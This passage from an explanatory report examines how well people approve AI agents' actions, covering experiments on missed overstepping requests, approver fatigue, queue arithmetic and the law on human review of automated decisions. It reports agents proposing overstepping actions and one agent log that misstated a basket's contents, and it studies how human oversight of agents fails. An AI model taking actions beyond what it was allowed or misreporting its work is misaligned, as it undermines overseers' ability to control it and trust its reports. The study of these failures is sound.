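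For a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that overstepped. Participants stopped 53.9% of the overstepping actions. Cutting the number of prompts almost in half therefore did not visibly make people more careful, though a session of about 11 minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter.

A third group first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions that came back to them. Overall, they stopped only about 40% of overstepping actions. Writing a rule may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. This comparison is a little weaker because Yan assigned some later participants directly to this group instead of at random. All three groups reported a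 similarly strong sense of control, so approvers' own reports aren't a good measure of how much control they have.

What approvers are shown also affects how many problems they catch. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests that look harmless unless the approver knows what happened earlier. In one, the user says that an outside auditor may receive only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks ordinary, so the approver can't spot the violation without knowing how the agent made the file.

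Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four displays. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. The rate fell to 43% when the prompt included the exact details of the action, and to 33% when it also showed the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps. It was 24% with the fourth display, which organized the same facts around the action's result, for example by stating that an attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, but the benefit of showing more evidence is clearer.

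| Test | Requests people should have refused | Share they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: coding commands | One per session | 14% |
| Yan: everyday errands, person decides all | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues: conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues: evidence arranged by result | 6 of 12 | 76% |

The higher figures come from tests in which bad requests were common. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when bad requests are rare, as they are in most offices. More evidence also made people slower and more inclined to refuse. With the last display, the typical decision took 33 seconds and people wrongly refused 14% of safe requests, compared with 16 seconds and 8% with the conventional prompt.

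Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are unsafe and that these rates still hold. For every 1,000 requests, the fuller display would stop about three more unsafe ones, but it would also cause about 58 more wrongful refusals and, at those typical times, nearly five more hours of reading. A company should therefore use it for high-risk requests, such as payments to new suppliers, but not for low-risk ones, such as stationery orders.

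A display that makes reviewers faster and more confident may not make them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the record of steps that a web-browsing agent shows its user. In a test with 12 people, the new version helped them find errors faster but made no meaningful difference to how often they correctly judged whether the agent's answer was right. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer with the new version than with the old one. People who accepted wrong answers often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable. In an earlier test, one participant relied on a log that listed three items in an online basket when the basket held only two.

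*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) had 22 people watch recordings of an agent using manipulative web pages and skip ahead whenever they disagreed with it. According to Hossain and colleagues, this oversight helped people avoid the manipulation but also narrowed their attention and added to their mental workload.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. An approver who can say yes with one click but has to type a paragraph to say no will probably let some doubtful requests through.

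### Review over months

Experiments last minutes, but an office manager may review the same agent for years. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Over seven months, they made 11,429 reviews, approving 30.1% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. They left 22% fewer comments on specific lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

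More approvals and fewer comments would be reasonable if the agents' code had improved. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality directly, so they can't rule this out. However, they found that proposed changes hadn't become smaller, and that approval of code written by people in the same projects fell over the period. The reviewers who became more approving also tended to be the ones who commented less. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), again found the rise in approvals but not the expected decline in the language of comments. The evidence that reviewers' behaviour changed is therefore stronger than the evidence that the change reflects fatigue.

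*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that review can fail in this way long before any error gets through, so a clean record doesn't prove that approvers are paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the agent's work gets more complex. It also recommends moving people between tasks and splitting long-running oversight into shifts. A company could measure attention more directly by occasionally planting bad but harmless requests, as Anthropic did, and counting how many its approvers catch.

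### The arithmetic of a queue

An approver who never tired would still have a limit. Suppose the office manager can review 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes on average. That is slower than the decisions in the experiments, but a request with several options and price quotes takes longer to check. If λ requests arrive each hour and she can handle μ, the average time from sending a request to receiving an answer is

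*W* = 1 / (μ − λ)

hours. With 15 arrivals an hour, this is 1/5 of an hour, or 12 minutes. With 19, it is a full hour. If arrivals reach 20, the queue has no stable length and tends to keep growing.

| Requests an hour | Average time to an answer | Share that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 minutes | 1% |
| 15 | 12 minutes | 8% |
| 18 | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 60 minutes | 61% |

The delay rises steeply because a busy approver has little spare time to catch up when three requests arrive together or one takes ten minutes. At 15 requests an hour she is free a quarter of the time, but at 19 she is free only 5% of it. If each agent sends three requests an hour, five agents send 15, which she can handle comfortably. A sixth raises the average wait to half an hour, and with a seventh, requests arrive faster than she can answer them.

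The formula assumes that requests arrive at random, that review times vary widely, and that she answers in order of arrival. If every review took exactly three minutes, the average at 19 an hour would be about 32 minutes. The average would exceed an hour if all the agents started work at nine and sent their requests together. Agents that stop while they wait send fewer new requests, so the queue can't grow forever, but those agents sit idle.

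A company with 19 requests an hour can bring the average time to a decision below four minutes by adding a second approver who shares the queue, or down to 12 minutes by removing four requests an hour. In the consultation, Microsoft argued for reducing the number of requests, with only higher-impact or uncertain actions going to people. The office manager can also shorten the queue without anyone deciding that she should. If she spends two minutes on each request instead of three, the average falls from an hour to about five and a half minutes, which gives her a reason to read less when the queue is full. Yu and colleagues found that the typical wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 while comments became fewer, which is consistent with this pressure.

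Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, uses a simulation to show how sending more requests to a person can make a system less safe. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach a capacity *C*, and then gets worse with each review. After ℓ reviews, the chance of catching a dangerous action is

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

With a capacity of 25, the chance falls to 60% by the 45th review and to its minimum of 20% at the 65th. Turan applied this to 125 proposed actions, with a language model choosing which ones to pass on to the reviewer. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions, even though the language model had let some dangerous actions run without review.

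The result depends on the assumed curve, so it shows what could happen, but a company can't use it to decide what share of requests to send for review. The simulated reviewer also starts out perfect, whereas Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on. If the catch rate fell from 17% to 5%, the expected saving from asking about the earlier $10,000 invoice, which had a 2% chance of error, would fall from $34 to $10, less than the $25 it costs to ask.

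### Search, ask or keep working

An agent can sometimes find an answer itself instead of asking the approver. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that send questions to the same person, each missing one fact it needs to finish its task. In each period, an agent can search the records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send a question and keep working while it waits. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model penalizes delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

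A failed search makes the next one less promising, because it suggests that the fact isn't in the records at all. Let *p* be the chance that the records contain it, and α the chance that a single search finds it if they do. After *k* failures, the chance that the next search succeeds is

*q*(*k*) = *p*α(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup> / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − α)<sup>*k*</sup>)

With *p* = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search has a 30% chance of success, the second 21% and the third 14%. Suppose a period of delay and an answer each carry a loss of 1, a search carries a loss of 0.1, and the person is free half the time. An agent that has already asked would avoid a loss of 3 by finding the fact itself, with 1 from the answer and 2 from the average wait of two periods. It should keep searching while *q*(*k*) × 3 is more than 0.1, so it should give up after five failures.

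An agent can ask a person a question before it has finished searching for the answer. If the question would disturb the person little, the agent does best to ask at once, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. An agent may also have reason to ask sooner if it has other work to do. For example, it can compare suppliers while the office manager looks up the delivery date, whereas searching for the date itself would take time away from the comparison. Wang and colleagues conclude that the number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of how well it uses people's attention.

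It is harder to choose which question the person should answer first. Wang and colleagues prove that no formula that scores each task separately, based on its urgency and the chance that the agent will find the answer itself, always ranks the tasks in the best order.

In their example, delaying the urgent task A costs 4 per period, and the fact it needs is 75% likely to be in the records. Delaying task B costs 1 per period, and the fact it needs is 10% likely to be there. The person is always free, and one search settles whether the records hold the answer. Each further period with one task outstanding costs that task's delay plus 0.1 for asking and answering. If the person answers A first during the search for B's fact, there is a 90% chance that B will still need her, so the expected cost is 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99. If she answers B first during the search for A's fact, the expected cost is 0.25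 × 4.1 = 1.025. She should therefore start with A.

Now add task C, which carries a penalty of 0.5 per period and which only the person can settle. If she starts with A, both B and C will probably be waiting afterwards. If she starts with B, A will probably be resolved without her, and she can go straight to C. The total penalty is now 7.36 if she starts with B and 7.65 if she starts with A. A and B themselves haven't changed, so a fixed score for each task can't rank A first without C and B first with it.

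Finding the best plan exactly takes too long when there are many tasks, so Wang and colleagues solve the problem exactly only for each task alone and for each pair of tasks. The difference between a pair's total delay penalty and the sum of its two separate penalties is the penalty added by sharing a person. For example, suppose two stalled tasks have delay penalties of 4 and 1 per period and the person is free half the time. The less urgent task waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a penalty of 2. Their *pairwise policy* adds up these penalties and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated total.

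In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the lowest possible. It reduced cost by 18% compared with always asking about the most urgent task, 29% compared with searching once before asking, and 31% compared with asking in random order. Those rules are crude, and compared with a policy that planned well for each task but ignored the others, it reduced cost by only 1.1%. That reduction grew to 12% with 48 tasks, so coordinating across tasks matters most when one person oversees many agents.

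The model is about clarification questions. For an approval, a search has no chance of helping. If the waiting agents also have no other work, Wang and colleagues show that the person should answer the request with the highest delay cost first, so a queue of stalled approvals doesn't need the pairwise policy.

The model also assumes that every human answer is correct. Under its policy, the agent would ask the office manager whenever an answer was worth her time, and would treat her sixtieth answer as being as reliable as her first. If her accuracy falls as she works, each question has the further disadvantage of making her later answers less reliable. Estimating that effect would require a fatigue curve measured on real approvers. Anthropic's 17% and 5% are two points on such a curve, but only for coding commands.

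## What the law requires of human approval

A company can choose its own approval gates for most purchases. No law requires an office manager to approve a $740 printer, for example. The company has less freedom when an agent's work affects decisions about someone's job, credit or home. The European Union and some US states have rules on what a person must do before or after such decisions. Singapore and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have published voluntary guidance.

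| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that decide how to use personal data | In force since 2018 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Providers of high-risk systems, with related duties for users | Applies to listed employment systems from December 2, 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | Companies that organise work through apps or websites | National laws due by December 2, 2026 |
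| Colorado SB26-189 | Anyone doing business in the state who uses a covered system | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with enforcement on hold |
| California's privacy regulations | Larger businesses and those that handle a lot of personal data | Take effect January 1, 2027 |
| Singapore's agentic AI framework | Nobody (voluntary) | Published in January 2026 |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody (voluntary) | Published in 2023, with work on agents under way |

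### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A dismissal clearly qualifies. One cancelled shift probably doesn't, although repeated cancellations that halved someone's pay might.

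An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if legislation allows it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because an employee may not feel free to refuse.

An employer cannot avoid Article 22 just by having a manager click "approve", according to guidelines the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. As evidence, the authorities expect the organisation's written risk assessment to record what the human does and at what stage.

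The *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023 extended the article to some companies that never make the final decision. A lender had turned down a loan applicant after receiving a poor assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. Without this ruling, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the lender couldn't explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to.

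The same reasoning could apply to an agent. If a retailer buys a service that scores staff for reliability, and its managers dismiss nearly everyone with a low score, the supplier may be making the decisions even though a manager signs each dismissal letter. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong. Frequent agreement doesn't prove strong reliance, since managers may check each case properly and find that the score was right. The retailer therefore needs a record of what the managers checked.

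In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court added that people can ask which procedures and principles the company actually applied to their data, and that a complicated formula isn't a sufficient answer.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal kept the word "solely", so it would still be unclear what counts as real human involvement. An employer would need to check whether the change has passed before relying on it. Britain has already rewritten its version in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which treats a decision as solely automated when there is no *meaningful* human involvement.

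### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR regulates decisions, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act regulates how companies design the systems behind them. A provider must build a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
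- stop it safely

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems for hiring, promotion and dismissal, for monitoring performance, and for allocating tasks based on people's behaviour or personal traits. An agent that offers a Saturday shift to everyone who has the day off is probably not on the list, but one that chooses people by how often they have accepted shifts before may well be.

The article requires that a person be able to intervene, but it doesn't generally require anyone to approve each output, so a provider could comply with a design in which the human only watches. The exception is remote identification of people by face or other biometric data, where two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

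Article 26 requires an employer that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and tell workers and their representatives before it starts using the system. The logs would show what the agent recommended and perhaps when someone approved it, but not whether that person had read anything before approving.

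An amendment moved the start of these duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The GDPR and national employment law are therefore the main laws that apply today when a company has an agent recommend dismissals in Europe.

### Couriers and drivers

The strictest European rule covers people who find work through an app, whether they are employees or self-employed. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end their contract or account, or any decision that does them equivalent harm. Unlike the GDPR, the directive makes no exception for consent.

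The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems. These people need the competence, training and authority to override an automated decision, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. At least every two years, the platform must also evaluate the effects of its automated decisions together with workers' representatives.

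Diez's *From Hire to Fire* describes an American example of the kind of case these rules are meant to prevent. In 2021, an automated system cut off an Amazon Flex driver after years of good performance, and when the driver complained, the replies were automated too.

The directive protects workers mainly through national laws, which member states had to pass by December 2, 2026. The Commission can take a state that missed the deadline to court, but until that state passes its law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform. Older national laws provide only some of the same protection. Spain's 2021 law on delivery riders, for example, gives workers' representatives information about the algorithms that affect working conditions, but it doesn't require a human to decide before a platform closes an account. Whether a courier has that protection therefore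 depends on the country.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's law applies to more ordinary office work than the EU rules do, because it covers systems that only advise. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers a system if its output "materially influences" a consequential decision about someone's employment, housing, credit, education, insurance, health care or public benefits. The output must be more than a trivial factor, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking people or recommending an action. The act excludes routine scheduling that doesn't affect pay or access to work, and tools that only organise information for a person to review.

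The state's attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that make it harder for an employer to claim that a recommendation had no influence because a manager made the final choice. An output is presumed to have materially influenced the decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends something about a person and the employer reviewed it before or while deciding, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a recruiter's newsletter that quotes the adopted text. The employer can rebut that presumption with evidence about the person who decided.

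The rules give the example of a hiring manager who studies work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees an AI score for each. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The manager can probably rebut it "so long as the hiring manager can provide evidence of the review", but a manager who simply hires the top name on a ranked list cannot rebut it.

The attorney general's office had considered two versions of this test, which differed mainly in how much an employer would have to show to rebut the presumption, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). Business groups wanted employers to have to show less. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) urged the office, on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, to narrow the presumption in the October draft to the wording of the act. This objection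 has some merit, because the act requires the output to affect the outcome, while the presumption is based on someone having looked at the output. But only the employer knows how its manager decided, so without a presumption a worker or the state would find it very hard to prove that the output influenced the decision.

The act is not yet being enforced. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April 2026 over the earlier law that the act replaced, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement has been suspended since then. Staney adds that the suspension lasts until two weeks after the judge rules, and that the adopted rules were still not final on December 3. Once enforcement begins, only the attorney general can bring a case under the act. Until 2030, a company normally has 60 days to fix a violation before facing a case, if the attorney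 general thinks a fix is possible and the company didn't break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The attorney general's office has said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw complains that this statement doesn't bind the office.

### A recommended dismissal

Suppose that in February 2027 an agent that monitors attendance at a Denver shop sends the manager the message "17 late arrivals in 23 shifts, dismissal recommended", and she approves. A dismissal is almost certainly a consequential decision under the act. The definition doesn't mention dismissal, but the act counts employees as consumers, and an adverse outcome includes a decision that terminates an opportunity.

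Because the manager saw the recommendation, the presumption applies. To rebut it, the shop would need evidence of the following kinds.

| What the rules look for | What the shop could keep |
|---|---|
| An independent review of substantial information besides the agent's output | The clock-in records she opened and her notes of a talk with the employee |
| Enough time for the review | The times at which she received the file and decided |
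| Authority to make her own review | A written policy that she may reject the advice or give a warning instead |
| Knowledge of the subject | Her training in discipline and employment rules |
| A decision that differed from the output | Not available here, because she followed the recommendation |

The last item could help if the rules let the shop cite other cases, such as one where the agent wanted to dismiss an employee and the manager kept them. That would also give managers a reason to overrule the agent occasionally for show. An employer whose agent is usually right should focus on the first item.

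A manager who approved the request within a minute, after reading only the message, would have almost no evidence that she had reviewed it properly. The approval record described earlier, which includes the exact request and the time of the answer, would count against her. The same record would support the shop if she had read the attendance file, asked the employee for an explanation and checked what the handbook prescribes.

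If the shop can't rebut the presumption, it must tell the employee in plain language, within 30 days, what it decided and what part the agent played. The August draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would also have required the shop to describe the human reviewer's role and give specific reasons. Those reasons would have had to be more specific than "internal policy"; "late for 17 of 23 shifts" would probably have been enough.

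The employee can then have wrong personal data corrected, such as a shift the agent counted as late because the clock was fast. She can also ask for "meaningful human review", which the shop must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) notes that the adopted rules specify when a company may refuse. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to change the decision, know which factors produced the agent's answer, and look at the primary evidence without defaulting to that answer. According to Staney, the shop has 10 days to confirm the request and 45 to finish the review, and it may not use AI to assist.

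These time limits are long for someone without wages. If the notice arrives on the thirtieth day and the employee replies at once, the review could end 75 days after the dismissal. An employee who earned $25 an hour and worked 40 hours a week would lose about $10,700 in pay over that time. The act's definition of meaningful review also doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the manager who approved the dismissal.

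If the shop rebuts the presumption, the agent no longer counts as a covered system for this decision, and the employee loses these rights to notice and review. That gives employers a strong reason to review properly the first time. But an employee can't easily challenge a review she never hears about, and a manager who read the whole file may still have been swayed by the recommendation at the top.

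The shop might instead tell the agent to list the late arrivals without recommending anything. That could take the agent outside the act, as long as it makes no inferences or classifications that influence the decision. Sorting the 17 arrivals into "excused" and "unexcused" is classifying. Leaving the employee's explanations out of the file may influence the manager more than an open recommendation would, even though the agent appears only to organise information.

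*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's regulations cover a system only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. A system doesn't do that if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The regulations also apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado has no minimum size. At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent recommended a dismissal that people then reviewed. A similar dismissal there in 2027 would probably fall outside the regulations if the reviewers met the conditions for human review, and a small shop would be exempt in any case.

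### Voluntary guidance

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, the government body responsible for digital industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It deals with agents more directly than any of the laws above. The framework advises companies to limit what an agent can reach before they deploy it, and to set checkpoints at which a person must approve, particularly before irreversible or high-stakes actions such as payments and deletions. Unusual behaviour by the agent can also trigger a checkpoint. The framework recommends giving approvers requests they can understand quickly instead of raw logs, training them to recognise common failures, and auditing whether the oversight works.

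No company has to follow this advice or keep evidence that it did. Existing Singapore law still applies to whatever the agent does, so a company can't excuse a wrongful dismissal by pointing to its checkpoints.

NIST's general framework for managing AI risk is also voluntary. It calls for organisations to define who oversees an AI system and to document and assess that oversight, but it doesn't specify when a human must approve an action or set a standard for the review. In February 2026 NIST launched an initiative on standards for agents, and its cybersecurity centre sought comments on how to identify agents, manage the authority people delegate to them, and link an agent's action to the human who authorised it. Such standards could make it easier to prove that a human approved an action, but they wouldn't show that the human had reviewed it carefully.

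Voluntary guidance can gain legal force indirectly, because a customer may write it into a contract or a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company would have done. Following it does not protect a company in Colorado, where even complying with the act is no defence to a claim under another law.

### Protection or blame

All the binding rules assume that a person can catch an agent's mistakes. Ben Green disputed this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithmic advice. People often defer to bad advice, override good advice, or apply advice unevenly across groups, so they can't reliably do what the policies require.

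Green's second argument is that promising human oversight can let a government adopt a flawed algorithm that the public would otherwise reject. When the algorithm then harms someone, the agency and its supplier can blame the official who approved the result. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would have a chance to review both before the agency adopts the algorithm.

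One reply is that catching errors isn't the only reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other roles, including giving reasons, treating people with dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. A manager who meets an employee before dismissing them may do some good even if she is no better than the agent at judging lateness. However, the paper too criticises laws that put a human in the loop without saying what the human is for. The role determines what the person needs, such as time with the employee to show respect or access to the data to find errors.

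In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux argues that institutions should be designed to account for overseers who may be incompetent or badly motivated. Laux draws on the way democracies limit officials, and recommends measures such as limited terms, decisions by more than one person, and outside scrutiny. This argument supports supervising reviewers, but it leaves open whether a given reviewer can do the job at all.

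The evidence on detection supports Green where requests are frequent and quick, as in the test where people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. It is less clear for dismissals, which are rare. A manager can spend an hour on one, and the employee can supply facts the agent didn't have. Green also studied government algorithms, and a private employer has no obligation to hold a public debate before it buys an agent. If the law dropped the requirement for human review without replacing it, some workers would be in the same position as the Amazon driver.

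The newer rules address part of the criticism. Colorado requires employers to produce evidence of a review, not just assert that one happened. Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment filed on the draft rules, asked for more, including records of what reviewers considered and reasons specific enough for people to challenge. But even complete records would show only that the manager had time, authority and documents. Nobody has to show that managers like her notice when the agent is wrong. An employer could test this by planting errors, as Anthropic did, but none of these laws expressly requires it.

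The rules also limit how far companies can shift blame. Colorado's duties fall on companies, not on the manager who approved the decision. If a decision breaks the state's discrimination law, the developer and the employer share fault according to what each did, and a contract that makes one of them cover the other's share is generally void. The Platform Work Directive protects reviewers who overrule a system, but it doesn't expressly protect the person most likely to take the blame, a reviewer who approves a bad recommendation because the company gave her two minutes to read it.
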